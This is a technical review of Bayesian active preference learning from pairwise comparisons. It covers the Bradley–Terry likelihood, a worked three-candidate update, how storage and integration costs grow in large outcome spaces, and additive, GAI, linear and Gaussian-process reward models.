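# Active preference learning in large outcome spaces and the cost of Bayesian belief updates

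## How active preference learning works when every reward function can be listed

Active preference learning is a family of methods in which a computer system learns what a person wants by asking them to compare options. The system keeps a probability distribution over the preferences the person might have. It asks which of two options is better, updates the distribution based on the answer, and uses the updated distribution to choose the next question. The learning is called "active" because the system chooses its questions, whereas a passive learner uses whatever comparisons it is given.

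Comparisons are popular because people find it much easier to say which of two robot movements looks better than to score or demonstrate one. In *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh (2024) point out that people cannot reliably put a number on how good a movement is, and that even experts struggle to demonstrate a good movement on a robot with many joints. However, each answer carries little information, at most one bit for a choice between two options, as Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh note in *APReL* (2021), so it matters a good deal which questions the learner asks.

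The approach has roots in decision analysis. In *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000) wanted to advise pregnant women on prenatal tests, where the right choice depends heavily on how a woman feels about a miscarriage or having a child with Down's syndrome. Clinicians often applied one "universal" set of values, which led to a blanket recommendation of testing for women over 35. Chajewska, Koller and Parr instead treated each woman's values as a random variable and used questions to reduce the uncertainty about them. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) applied actively chosen comparisons to robots, using pairs of manoeuvres by a simulated car.

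Recommender systems use the same loop. *Synthetic Dialogue Generation for Interactive Conversational Elicitation & Recommendation (ICER)* (Ryu, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) describes a film recommender that asks simulated viewers which of several films they prefer, or whether they want something more romantic, and updates its belief after every reply. For language models, *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) chooses which two chatbot answers to have judged. It matched or beat fixed ways of choosing with as little as one-sixth of the labelled data, but another language model did the judging, so the saving may differ with human judges.

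### Outcomes, states and trajectories

An *outcome* is anything a person can be asked to compare with something else, such as a film, a chatbot's answer, or the course of a pregnancy. A *reward function* is a rule that gives each outcome a number for how good it is. Decision theorists call it a utility function.

In robotics the outcome is usually a *trajectory*. A *state* describes the situation at one moment, for instance the position of every joint in a robot arm and of the cup it is carrying. A trajectory is a sequence of states, together with the actions that lead from one to the next. The person watches two whole trajectories and picks one. The reward function, however, often works on single states, and the reward of a trajectory $\xi$ is then the sum over the states $s_t$ along it:

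$$R(\xi) = \sum_t r(s_t)$$

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, simulate a robot arm that carries a coffee cup past a laptop and a person. Each trajectory has 21 points, so a question comparing two trajectories involves 42 states but only two outcomes. The answer depends on the difference between the two trajectories' sums. Two trajectories with the same total therefore count as equally good, even if one keeps a steady distance from the person and the other swings close once and otherwise stays far away.

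Older papers use these terms loosely. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, uses "state" for what this report calls an outcome, and later for the unknown utility function.

### Bayes' rule and the Bradley–Terry model

The system's *belief* is its probability distribution over reward functions at a given moment. The belief before an answer is the *prior* and the belief after it is the *posterior*, which then serves as the prior for the next question. Bayes' rule gives the step from one to the other. For a candidate reward function $R$ and an answer $y$ to a query $Q$,

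$$P(R \mid y, Q) = \frac{P(y \mid Q, R)\,P(R)}{\sum_{R'} P(y \mid Q, R')\,P(R')}$$

The term $P(y \mid Q, R)$ is the *likelihood*, the probability of that answer if $R$ were the true reward function. The denominator adds up the same product over all the candidates, so that the posterior probabilities sum to one. The denominator is also the probability that the system assigned to the answer before receiving it.

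The likelihood needs a model of how people answer, and people make mistakes. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring outcome A to outcome B is a logistic function of the difference in reward:

$$P(A \succ B \mid R) = \frac{e^{\beta R(A)}}{e^{\beta R(A)} + e^{\beta R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,[R(A) - R(B)]}}$$

The probability of each choice depends only on the difference in reward between the two outcomes, so adding ten to the reward of every outcome doesn't change it. When the outcomes are equally good, the person picks each with probability one half. With $\beta = 1$, the person picks the better outcome 73% of the time when its reward is one point higher and 88% of the time when it is two points higher.

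The temperature parameter $\beta$ sets how reliable the answers are. At zero the person chooses at random, and at three they choose an option with a one-point higher reward 95% of the time. The name is misleading because its meaning varies between papers. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) multiplies rewards by the temperature, as in the formula above, so a higher value means more accurate answers. Ryu and colleagues divide by it, so a higher value means more noise. *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (2023) uses the term "precision constant" for a parameter that rises with accuracy, which is probably the better name. Doubling $\beta$ has the same effect as doubling every reward, so a system that has only comparisons cannot distinguish strong preferences from careful answers unless it fixes one of the two scales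 in advance.

Bayes' rule does not specify the initial prior. *Preference Construction* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) starts from a uniform one. Chajewska and colleagues propose estimating it from databases of earlier patients' values. Merker and colleagues base it on the person's own demonstrations, but make it flat on any aspect of the task, such as distance from a bystander, that the person paid little attention to in a demonstration. In simulation, this beat the standard prior by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. The standard prior inherits errors from the demonstrations, and the early questions are used to correct them.

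### Three candidates and two answers

Suppose there are three outcomes, and the system considers only three reward functions.

| Candidate | Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| R2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| R3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The prior is uniform, one third each, and $\beta = 1$. The system asks "A or B?" and the person says A. Under R1, A leads by one point, so the likelihood is $1/(1+e^{-1}) = 0.731$. Under R2 and R3, A trails by one point, so the likelihood is $1/(1+e^{1}) = 0.269$. The system multiplies each prior by its likelihood, adds up the products, and divides each product by the sum. (The figures are rounded for display only.)

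| Candidate | Prior | Likelihood of "A over B" | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 0.333 | 0.731 | 0.2437 | 0.576 |
| R2 | 0.333 | 0.269 | 0.0896 | 0.212 |
| R3 | 0.333 | 0.269 | 0.0896 | 0.212 |
| Sum | 1 | | 0.4230 | 1 |

The system then chooses a second query from the three possible pairs. A common way to score queries is by information gain, the expected drop, in bits, in uncertainty about the reward function. "A or C?" scores 0.30 bits, compared with 0.16 for repeating "A or B?" and 0.15 for "B or C?", so the system asks "A or C?". The person chooses A again. A is two points higher than C under R1, two points lower under R2, and one point higher under R3.

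| Candidate | Prior | Likelihood of "A over C" | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 0.576 | 0.881 | 0.5074 | 0.738 |
| R2 | 0.212 | 0.119 | 0.0253 | 0.037 |
| R3 | 0.212 | 0.731 | 0.1549 | 0.225 |
| Sum | 1 | | 0.6876 | 1 |

The second answer almost rules out R2, which gives C a much higher reward than A. It does little to separate R1 from R3, because both rank A above C. R3's probability even rises slightly.

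The opening question was arbitrary. A system that used information gain from the start would have begun with "A or C?". The same two answers in the other order would have produced the same final belief, since the likelihoods multiply. Multiplying them assumes that, for a given reward function, one answer does not affect another. Wang and colleagues state this assumption, but it is doubtful when a question is asked twice, because a person will probably repeat the first answer.

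### Why keep the whole distribution

A simpler system would keep R1, the best fit, and discard the others. Much of the field does something like this. Melikidze and colleagues describe standard training from human feedback as using a single point estimate of the reward. In the example, both systems would end up recommending A, so why keep track of the other reward functions?

The distribution over reward functions shows what is still uncertain. After two answers, most of the probability not on R1 is on R3, which differs from R1 mainly over whether A beats B. This suggests asking "A or B?" next, and the calculation confirms that this question now has the highest information gain of the three pairs. A system that holds only R1 has no uncertainty to reduce and no basis for preferring one question to another.

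The distribution also lets the system choose cautiously. Before the first question, B has the highest average reward, at 1.33, compared with 1.00 for A and 0.67 for C. Only R3 ranks B first, but no candidate reward function ranks it last, so B is the sensible choice at that point. After one answer, A moves ahead of B, 1.36 to 1.21.

The system can also calculate the expected loss from stopping now. At the end of the example, recommending A loses nothing if R1 is true, two points if R2 is true and one point if R3 is true, so the expected loss is 2 × 0.037 + 1 × 0.225, or about 0.30. Chajewska and colleagues keep asking questions until the expected loss falls below a preset threshold. A system that kept only R1 would calculate a loss of zero and stop immediately. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) uses a different stopping rule, which assigns a penalty to every question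 and ends the session when no question is worth its penalty.

Bayesian updating can recover from a wrong answer. Some older methods treat each answer as a hard constraint and discard every reward function that violates it. Under that rule, "A over B" would have eliminated R2 and R3 immediately, and if the person had answered by mistake, no later answer could have restored the true reward function. With Bayesian updating, if the system asks "A or B?" again and the person says B, the two likelihoods cancel and each candidate's probability returns to one third. Wang and colleagues give this ability to recover as one of the two main reasons for the Bayesian approach, the other being its use in choosing questions.

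None of this helps if the list leaves out the person's true reward function. *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations* (Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić, 2020) uses a finite list to infer both what a person wants and how skilled the person is, and warns that the robot may meet somebody whom no entry on the list describes well. In the three-candidate example, suppose the person ranks A first, C second and B last, an order that is not in the table. Both answers so far fit that ranking. The system then asks "B or C?" and the person says C. R1 favoured B, yet its probability rises from 0.738 to 0.787, because R2, which favoured C, had almost no probability left, and R3 gave C an even lower chance than R1 did.

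Bayes' rule only compares the candidate reward functions with one another, so a poor candidate can get the highest probability if the others are worse. The only hint of this is the normalising sum, which is the probability the system gave that answer before seeing it, here 0.25. One answer that unlikely means little, but a long run of them would be a reason to distrust the list of candidates.

### The operations that cost nothing here

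The example relied on three operations that are easy to overlook because they are so simple. First, the system listed every candidate reward function. Second, it evaluated the likelihood under each one by reading two numbers from a table and subtracting. Third, it evaluated every possible query to choose one. With three pairs, two possible answers to each, and three candidate reward functions, this required eighteen likelihoods.

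Carreno-Medrano and colleagues say the main merit of a finite list of reward functions is that the sum in Bayes' rule is easy to compute. When rewards can vary continuously, that sum becomes an integral, and Wang and colleagues find no closed formula for it when answers follow the Bradley–Terry model and the prior is uniform. Evaluating a likelihood takes longer when each outcome is a trajectory and the reward function is a neural network. The number of pairs to try also grows roughly with the square of the number of outcomes.

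## Counting what grows as the problem gets larger

A learner has to store its belief, integrate over it (to normalise the posterior or predict the next answer), and search for the next query. With three candidates, each task took a few multiplications. As a problem grows, one of these tasks can become impossible while the others still take little computation, so it matters whether "large" refers to the number of outcomes, reward parameters, possible queries or answers.

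### Outcomes

Suppose the outcomes are flats to rent, each described by 20 yes/no attributes, such as whether it has a balcony. That makes 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible flats. The most permissive belief lets the reward of every flat vary freely. Boutilier takes this approach, treating a reward function over $n$ outcomes as a point in an $n$-dimensional cube and the belief as a density over that cube. For the flats, the cube has more than a million dimensions.

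A single reward function of this kind takes about 8 MB, at 8 bytes per number. A Gaussian belief over such functions that records how every pair of rewards varies together needs about 2^40 numbers, or 8.8 terabytes.

Free rewards also make each answer less useful. If the prior treats the rewards as independent, learning that someone likes one flat with a balcony doesn't change the beliefs about other flats with balconies. Even if the person never makes a mistake, finding the best flat takes at least 1,048,575 comparisons, because every other flat must lose at least once. Jamieson and Nowak (2011) point out in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* that standard sorting takes about $n \log_2 n$ comparisons to produce a complete ranking, which is about 21 million here.

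### Reward parameters

The usual way to avoid this growth is to compute the reward from a few features of the outcome. A linear reward function has the form $R(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ lists the features of outcome $x$ and $w$ lists their weights. The belief is then a distribution over the weights, so its size no longer depends on the number of outcomes.

The simplest way to store that distribution is to extend the table from the toy example. With ten weights and ten allowed levels for each, the table has 10^10 cells and takes up 80 GB, which fits on a large server. With twenty weights, it has 10^20 cells and takes up 800 million terabytes. At a billion cells per second, one Bayesian update takes ten seconds on the smaller table and about 3,000 years on the larger one. Ten levels per weight is also a coarse grid, and doubling the number of levels makes the ten-weight table 1,024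 times bigger.

Even small catalogues can get close to this limit. Guo and Sanner (2010), in *Real-time Multiattribute Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Pairwise Comparison Queries*, tested their method on 20 artificial items with three attributes, which had two, two and five options. They gave each option its own weight, nine in total, so a grid with ten levels per weight would have had a billion cells. Instead, they stored a mean and a standard deviation for each weight, which took 18 numbers.

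### Possible queries

With $m$ outcomes there are $m(m-1)/2$ pairs to ask about. The Boston housing dataset that Guo and Sanner used has 506 items, which make 127,765 pairs. The million flats make about 500 billion pairs.

Continuous outcomes are worse because the number of pairs depends on how finely the system divides each dimension. In *Projective Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, Mikkola, Todorović and colleagues (2020) put the growth at $K^{2D}$ for $K$ grid points in each of $D$ dimensions. One of their examples is a molecule settling on a surface, where each placement is described by three numbers for position and three for orientation. Ten grid points for each number would give a million placements and about 500 billion pairs.

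Search time also depends on how long each pair takes to score. Guo and Sanner scored a pair by how much the answer should reduce the expected loss, which requires a trial belief update for every possible answer. With 20 items and 190 pairs, choosing one question took 10.4 seconds on a desktop computer of the time, or about 55 milliseconds per pair. At that rate, choosing one question for the housing data would take almost two hours, but Guo and Sanner did not run the full search on it.

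Other scores take much less computation. Zhou and Biyik estimate information gain from 100 posterior samples, which are reward functions drawn at random from the belief. A learner using this method can compute the reward of all 506 items once under each sample, which takes 50,600 evaluations. Scoring each pair then takes only subtractions and logistic functions, and a modern computer can score all 127,765 pairs in about a second. So the number of pairs matters most when each pair needs its own belief update, or when there are too many outcomes to list. For long lists, Vendrov et al. (*Gradient-Based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation*) improve a query by gradient steps without enumerating the items. Evaluating even one likelihood can be slow if the system must first compute a plan to find out what an outcome is worth.

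### Why comparisons leave no simple formula

Updating is harder with comparisons than with numerical ratings. If ratings have Gaussian errors, a Gaussian prior leads to a Gaussian posterior, with standard formulas for its mean and covariance. Comparisons do not preserve this Gaussian form, and *Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization* (2020) notes that no known family of priors keeps its form after yes/no answers about several weights. *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data* (2026) makes the same contrast between ratings and comparisons, and *Active Preference Learning over Latent Preference Archetypes for Many-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (2026) still treats exact inference as intractable.

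The simplest case is a person who never makes a mistake. With a linear reward function, preferring A over B means that $w \cdot (\phi(A) - \phi(B)) > 0$. The boundary is a hyperplane through the origin (a line when there are two weights, a plane when there are three), and the answer rules out every weight vector on one side of it. After several answers, the belief is a truncated Gaussian, which is the original Gaussian restricted to one wedge-shaped region.

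This belief is easy to store. Twenty answers about ten weights amount to 200 numbers, and checking whether a particular $w$ is still possible takes 20 short sums. The normalising constant, which is the share of the original Gaussian inside the wedge, is harder to compute. With two weights and a circular Gaussian, it is the wedge's angle divided by 360 degrees. With three, it is the area of a patch on a sphere, which also has a textbook formula. With four or more, there is no elementary formula in general. The average reward of an outcome and the probability of the next answer also depend on integrals over this region.

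Benavoli and Azzimonti (2024), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, use sampling to avoid computing the integral. To learn somebody's preferred room temperature from 19 comparisons, they drew 60,000 samples with a method that stays inside the region the comparisons allow. Drawing from the prior and discarding samples that contradict the answers would soon fail, because if each of 20 answers halves the remaining probability, only about one draw in a million would be kept. A similar loss causes weight collapse when beliefs are represented by samples.

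### How many pieces a wrong answer can create

If the person answers wrongly 10% of the time, however large the difference in reward, each answer multiplies the density by 0.9 on one side of the boundary and by 0.1 on the other, so neither side is ruled out. Boutilier shows that one such answer turns a Gaussian into a mixture of two truncated Gaussians, and says that the number of components doubles with every update. Guo and Sanner also write that this number grows exponentially.

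The number of regions doubles only while each new boundary cuts through every existing region. With two weights, the boundaries are lines through the origin, and each new line adds two regions. Three lines therefore make six regions, as *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) illustrates, whereas doubling would give eight. With three weights, the boundaries are planes. The earlier planes divide the $n$-th plane into $2(n-1)$ sectors, and each sector splits one region in two. The first plane makes two regions, so 20 planes make $2 + 2(1 + 2 + \dots + 19) = 382$.

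The same argument works in any dimension. The new boundary is itself a space with one dimension fewer, and each part into which the earlier boundaries divide it splits one region. For $n$ answers and $d$ weights, the largest possible number of regions is

$$C(n,d) = 2\sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{n-1}{i}$$

Cover and Efron trace this result to Steiner, who proved it for two and three dimensions in 1826, and to Schläfli, who generalised it.

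| Answers | If every answer doubled the count | Maximum with 10 weights | Maximum with 3 weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 92 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 524,288 | 382 |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | 585,500,736 | 1,562 |

The number of regions grows exponentially until the number of answers, $n$, reaches the number of weights, $d$. After that it grows more slowly, eventually at the rate of $n^{d-1}$. With ten weights that is still fast, but with three a computer could easily list every region.

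The formula assumes that the boundaries are in general position, meaning that they do not line up in special ways. *Optimal Candidate Positioning in Multi-Issue Elections* (2025) proves that the formula is still an upper bound when they do. *Average-case Complexity of Teaching Convex Polytopes via Halfspace Queries* (2020) points out that boundaries from comparisons often line up. For example, three comparisons among A, B and C have eight possible combinations of answers, but at most six of them correspond to regions. The other two would require a reward function that ranks A above B, B above C and C above A, or the reverse, which is impossible.

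The number of regions depends on the choice of queries. In Boutilier's queries, a person chooses between an outcome and a gamble between the best and worst outcomes, so each query sets a threshold on the reward of a single outcome. Twenty thresholds create 2^20 regions if each is on a different outcome, but only 21 if they are all on the same one.

Guo and Sanner's statement does not fit their own answer model. In that model, the person always chooses correctly when the difference in reward exceeds a margin, and otherwise reports indifference. Each answer therefore restricts the weights to one region, and the posterior is a single truncated Gaussian, as Benavoli and Azzimonti derive for the same kind of answers. Exponential growth requires a fixed, non-zero chance of error, at least as many weights as answers, and no boundary that is redundant given the others.

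The learner doesn't have to store the regions, even if there are half a million of them. It can calculate the unnormalised density at any $w$ by multiplying the prior by 0.9 for each answer that $w$ predicts correctly and by 0.1 for each that it predicts incorrectly. The regions matter only for exact integration, where the normalising constant becomes a sum of up to 524,288 terms, each a ten-dimensional integral.

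The Bradley–Terry model has no regions, because the chance of error shrinks smoothly as the difference in reward grows. The closely related probit model replaces the logistic curve with the cumulative normal curve. Benavoli and Azzimonti show that a Gaussian prior with probit answers gives a skewed Gaussian posterior with an exact formula. However, the formula contains a normal probability with as many dimensions as there are answers, so 20 answers still require a 20-dimensional integral. They note that the logistic curve gives no such formula. With a linear reward function and a Gaussian prior, the logistic posterior still has a single peak, which makes a Gaussian approximation tempting.

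The integrals appear again when the learner chooses its next question. *Active Sampling for Pairwise Comparisons via Approximate Message Passing* (2020) avoids them by giving each outcome's score an independent Gaussian, because information gain would be too hard to compute from the exact posterior.

### Correlations between parameters

Independent Gaussians take little memory and computation, but comparisons mostly provide information about how parameters relate to one another. Suppose two weights have independent standard normal priors, and an error-free answer shows that the first is larger. The standard deviation of each weight falls only from 1 to 0.83, while the correlation between them rises from 0 to 0.47. A learner that stores the weights separately loses this correlation, so if it later receives evidence that the second weight is high, it won't raise its estimate of the first.

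Keeping these connections requires a covariance matrix, which has $d^2$ entries for $d$ parameters. A neural network with 17 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units and one output has 5,377 parameters:

$$(17 \times 64 + 64) + (64 \times 64 + 64) + (64 + 1) = 5{,}377$$

Its covariance matrix has about 29 million entries and takes up 231 MB, which is still manageable. Drawing posterior samples requires factorising the matrix, which takes around 50 billion arithmetic operations, or a second or so on a laptop. For a reward model with a billion parameters, the matrix would have 10^18 entries and take up 8 million terabytes. Zhou and Biyik avoid this quadratic growth by tracking uncertainty along only 200 directions, which requires 40,000 entries.

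A Gaussian process, the subject of Benavoli and Azzimonti's tutorial, places a distribution directly on reward functions rather than on a list of parameters. It uses a matrix of covariances between the rewards of different outcomes, which grows with the data. For $m$ data points, memory grows as $m^2$ and computing time as $m^3$. Going from a thousand points to a hundred thousand increases the memory needed from 8 MB to 80 GB and multiplies the computation by a million, unless the learner uses one of the standard approximations.

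### Computing time and human answers

A faster computer does not reduce the minimum number of questions a person has to answer. A two-way answer carries at most one bit because it has only two possible values, so $k$ answers can come out in at most $2^k$ ways. Telling $N$ equally likely candidates apart therefore requires $2^k \geq N$, or at least 20 answers for a million candidates.

Mistakes raise this minimum. If the person picks the better option 73% of the time, each answer gives at most 0.16 bits of information. Identifying one of a million candidates with near certainty then takes about 125 answers on average. At 88% accuracy, it takes about 42.

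This minimum grows far more slowly than the amount of computation. Picking out one cell of the ten-weight grid takes at least 34 error-free answers. With twenty weights, the minimum roughly doubles to 67 answers, which a person could give in a quarter of an hour. The table, however, becomes ten billion times bigger, too large for any computer to store.

Reaching the minimum would require every question to split the remaining probability in half, and such questions may not exist. Jamieson and Nowak study rankings in which a person prefers outcomes closer to some unknown ideal point. They show that even in two dimensions, an unlucky arrangement of $n$ outcomes can require $n-1$ comparisons. By their formula, ten outcomes in a plane allow only 916 rankings, compared with 3,628,800 without the geometric assumption, so the minimum falls from 22 answers to 10. Their algorithm skips every pair whose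 order already follows from earlier answers, and on average it needs only a number of comparisons proportional to $d \log n$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions.

Randomly chosen questions do far worse. Jamieson and Nowak's bound implies that, in ten dimensions, asking about a random half of all pairs determines the full ranking less than once in a thousand attempts. A system that only has to recommend something good does not need a full ranking and can stop much earlier.

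In a simulation from *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), a learner needed about 958 random queries to get its preference errors down to 10%. Choosing queries by information gain cut this to 563, and a rule that concentrates on unresolved preference boundaries cut it to 413. At ten seconds per answer, even 413 queries would take a person more than an hour.

Richer answers can exceed the one-bit limit. Mikkola and colleagues let a chemist rotate a molecule on screen to the angle at which it seems most likely to bind. If the chemist can distinguish 100 angles, one answer carries up to 6.6 bits.

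Each cost calls for a different kind of remedy.

| What grows | Example | Main difficulty | Kind of remedy | Section |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | 1,048,576 separate rewards | Storage and human answers | Compute rewards from a few features | Choosing a smaller space of reward functions |
| Reward parameters | 10^20 grid cells for 20 weights | Storage | Keep a limited set of posterior samples | Representing the belief by samples |
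| Answers | Up to 524,288 regions after 20 answers | Integration | Approximate the posterior with a simpler distribution | Replacing the belief with a Gaussian after each answer |
| Correlations | 29 million entries for 5,377 parameters | Storage and sampling | Track uncertainty in only part of the network | Beliefs over neural network reward models |
| Possible queries | 127,765 pairs from 506 items | Search | Score fewer pairs, or use a cheaper score | Choosing the next question without scoring every pair |
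| Human answers needed | At least 20 for a million candidates | The person's time | Ask more informative questions and consider fewer reward functions | Choosing the next question without scoring every pair; Choosing a smaller space of reward functions |

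## Choosing a smaller space of reward functions

When each flat's reward can vary independently of the rest, a learner can't infer anything about the other flats from an answer about one. It can avoid this problem by assuming that rewards follow a pattern, so that one answer changes its beliefs about many outcomes. This choice comes before all the others, and no later answer can put probability on a reward function outside the chosen family, however good the updating is.

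### Additive utility

The simplest pattern gives each attribute its own small table of values and adds up the entries:

$$R(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i(x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the value of attribute $i$ in outcome $x$, and the weight $u_i(x_i)$ is what that value contributes to the reward. Ten attributes with five values each make 5^10 = 9,765,625 outcomes but only 50 weights. Each value occurs in 1,953,125 outcomes, so an answer that raises one weight raises the predicted reward of all those outcomes.

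Comparisons can't determine all 50 weights, because adding the same amount to the weight of every value of one attribute raises all rewards equally and changes no comparison. That leaves four independent differences per attribute, or 40 unknowns.

An additive model assumes that each attribute is worth the same whatever the other attributes are. Suppose a tenant would enjoy a balcony on a quiet street but would never use one on a noisy street. The model adds the same value for a balcony in both places, so no choice of weights fits this tenant. Such cases seem to be common. *Utilities as Random Variables* (Chajewska and Koller, 2013) reports that earlier researchers looked for additive structure in databases of medical preferences and rarely found it.

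### Generalised additive independence

Generalised additive independence (GAI) allows tables for groups of attributes, and the groups may overlap:

$$R(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} u_j(x_{I_j})$$

where $x_{I_j}$ lists the values of the attributes in group $I_j$. If the ten attributes form a chain and each neighbouring pair makes a group, there are nine tables of 25 entries, or 225 in total. The overlaps make some entries redundant. Chajewska and Koller's counting rule subtracts five for each of the eight attributes that two pairs share, which leaves 185.

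| Groups | Table entries | Distinct unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| Ten single attributes | 50 | 41 |
| Nine neighbouring pairs | 225 | 185 |
| All 45 pairs | 1,125 | 761 |
| One group of all ten | 9,765,625 | 9,765,625 |

(One unknown in each row is a constant added to every reward, which comparisons cannot reveal.)

The chain can represent the tenant's view of balconies if balcony and street noise are neighbours in it. It can't represent interactions between attributes that share no group, or among three attributes at once.

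Overlap also makes single entries meaningless, as Braziunas and Boutilier (2012) show in *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* with a small example. Take $R = u_1(x_1, x_2) + u_2(x_2, x_3)$, and suppose two entries of $u_1$ that differ only in $x_2$ are 10 and 5. Subtracting 5 from every entry of $u_1$ with the first value of $x_2$, adding 5 to every entry with the second, and making the opposite changes in $u_2$ turns the two entries into 5 and 10 without changing the reward of any outcome. Asking a person what one entry is worth therefore makes no sense until the neighbouring tables are fixed.

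Braziunas and Boutilier's solution is local elicitation. For the group of attributes 4 and 5 in the chain, the system fixes attributes 3 and 6 at default values, because they share a group with 4 or 5. It then asks whether the person would prefer a guaranteed setting of the pair or a gamble between the pair's best and worst settings. The other six attributes contribute the same amount to both options, so the person can ignore them. A final round puts the groups on a common scale by asking at most two questions per group about complete outcomes, or at most 18 for the chain.

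The experiments used a simulated car-rental problem with 26 attributes and 61,917,364,224 possible cars. With the attributes in 13 groups of at most five, the reward function had only 378 parameters. Each question compared a single table entry with a threshold, so the program could keep an exact one-dimensional distribution for each entry, and choosing a question took about a second. Fifty chosen questions cut the loss from recommending the wrong car by at least half, while 100 random ones cut it by at most a fifth. However, the simulated users made no mistakes, and the program received the rewards of each group's best and worst settings in advance. Getting that information from real people could take another 26 questions about complete cars.

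The program also received the groups in advance. Chajewska and Koller tried to learn them from a database of other people's preferences. They treated each person's reward function as a random draw from a population of several types, each with its own grouping and a Gaussian distribution over its parameters. Their program searched for the groupings that best fit the database, and a new person's answers could then update the population's distribution.

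Chajewska and Koller's data came from 51 women at a prenatal clinic, who each rated 22 outcomes. The full problem had 108 outcomes, or 66 without the very unlikely ones, and rating 66 would take more than six hours at the usual pace of about ten an hour. The best models had three types of women with different groupings, but this is weak evidence for three types. In tests on artificial data with two types, 10 to 100 samples always produced one additive and one fully connected model, regardless of the true structure, and recovering roughly the right structure took 1,000 to 5,000 samples. Chajewska and Koller also say that their database was too small to reveal the true structure.

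### Linear rewards over trajectory features

Robot trajectories have no short list of attribute values, so designers describe them with numerical features. The linear reward $w \cdot \phi$ then applies, with each feature added up over the states:

$$R_w(\xi) = w \cdot \phi(\xi), \qquad \phi(\xi) = \sum_t \phi(s_t)$$

The unknowns are the $k$ weights in $w$. In the coffee-carrying task of Merker and colleagues, four features matter: the distance to the laptop, the distance to the person, the height above the table and how upright the cup is. Four more features describe irrelevant objects, such as an apple. Eight weights therefore determine the rewards of all 50,000 trajectories in the simulation. The system can compute $\phi(\xi)$ once for each trajectory and store it. Computing a likelihood then takes only eight multiplications and a logistic function.

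Additive and GAI models are linear too, with a feature for each table entry that equals one when the outcome matches the entry and zero otherwise. Methods for approximating a belief over linear weights therefore work for all three families.

Comparisons cannot distinguish large weights from a high $\beta$, so the weights need a fixed scale. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) therefore considers only weight vectors of length one, which makes values of $\beta$ comparable across candidates. Merker and colleagues allow any length up to one.

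Designers can write the features by hand, learn them from data, or ask a language model to suggest some from a description of the task. A long list of features is less likely to omit something important, but its irrelevant features can fit accidental patterns in the data. Merker and colleagues assume that a candidate list already exists and ask a language model how likely each feature on it is to be irrelevant. The higher that probability, the more strongly they hold the feature's weight near zero.

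A linear reward rises or falls at a constant rate as a feature increases, so it cannot be highest at a medium speed unless the designer adds the square of speed as another feature. With ten features, including every square and pairwise product adds 55 weights.

### Gaussian-process rewards

A Gaussian process avoids committing to a formula. The rewards of any finite set of outcomes have a joint Gaussian distribution, whose covariances come from a measure of how similar two outcomes are, which statisticians call a kernel. A common choice is

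$$k(x, x') = \exp\left(-\theta\,\lVert \Psi(x) - \Psi(x') \rVert^2\right)$$

where $\Psi(x)$ lists the outcome's features and $\theta$ controls how quickly similarity fades with distance. With $\theta = 1$, the rewards of two outcomes half a unit apart have a correlation of 0.78, and at two units it is 0.02. Evidence that one outcome is good therefore raises the expected reward of close ones and barely affects distant ones.

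The unknowns are now the rewards of the outcomes that the person has compared. After $N$ comparisons there are at most $2N$ such outcomes, so the covariance matrix has at most $2N \times 2N$ entries, which is 160,000 for 200 comparisons. The size of the matrix and the cubic computing time depend on the number of comparisons, not on the number of trajectories possible for the robot.

*Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2023) compared Gaussian process rewards with linear rewards, choosing questions by information gain for both. When the simulated person's true reward was a quadratic function of the features, the Gaussian process predicted answers better. When the true reward was linear, the linear model learned faster. The Gaussian process caught up in two of the three tasks, which had two and four features.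 In the third task, which involved a swimming robot and had ten features, it was still behind after 200 questions.

Ten people then taught a real robot a version of mini-golf with eight targets. Each person privately scored the targets from 2 to 9. The robot had only two features, the speed and angle of the shot, and no information about where the targets were. Each method learned from 15 answers per person, and its predictions were tested on five further questions per person.

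| Method | Correct predictions | Rating of the robot's best shot (1–9) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, chosen questions | 74% | 6.9 |
| Linear, chosen questions | 62% | 3.4 |
| Gaussian process, random questions | 62% | 5.1 |

The task suited the Gaussian process because a linear reward in speed and angle is always highest at a corner of the robot's range, so it can never rank a target in the middle first. Bıyık and colleagues note that a linear model could also represent the scores if it had the distance to each target as a feature. Each method's accuracy was measured on only 50 test answers, so the gap between 74% and 62% is six answers. The ratings are stronger evidence because they measure whether the robot did what the person wanted.

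With enough answers, this kernel can approximate any continuous function of the features, so the main limit is usually the amount of data. A sharp rule, such as never coming within 30 centimetres of a person, takes many comparisons near the boundary to learn because the kernel smooths over it. With many features, most outcomes are far apart, so each answer changes the belief about only a few of them. Bıyık and colleagues assume a small number of features for computational reasons. Choosing one question from 1,000 trajectories took their method about 83 seconds. A Gaussian process cannot account for anything the features leave out.

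### Features from a pretrained network

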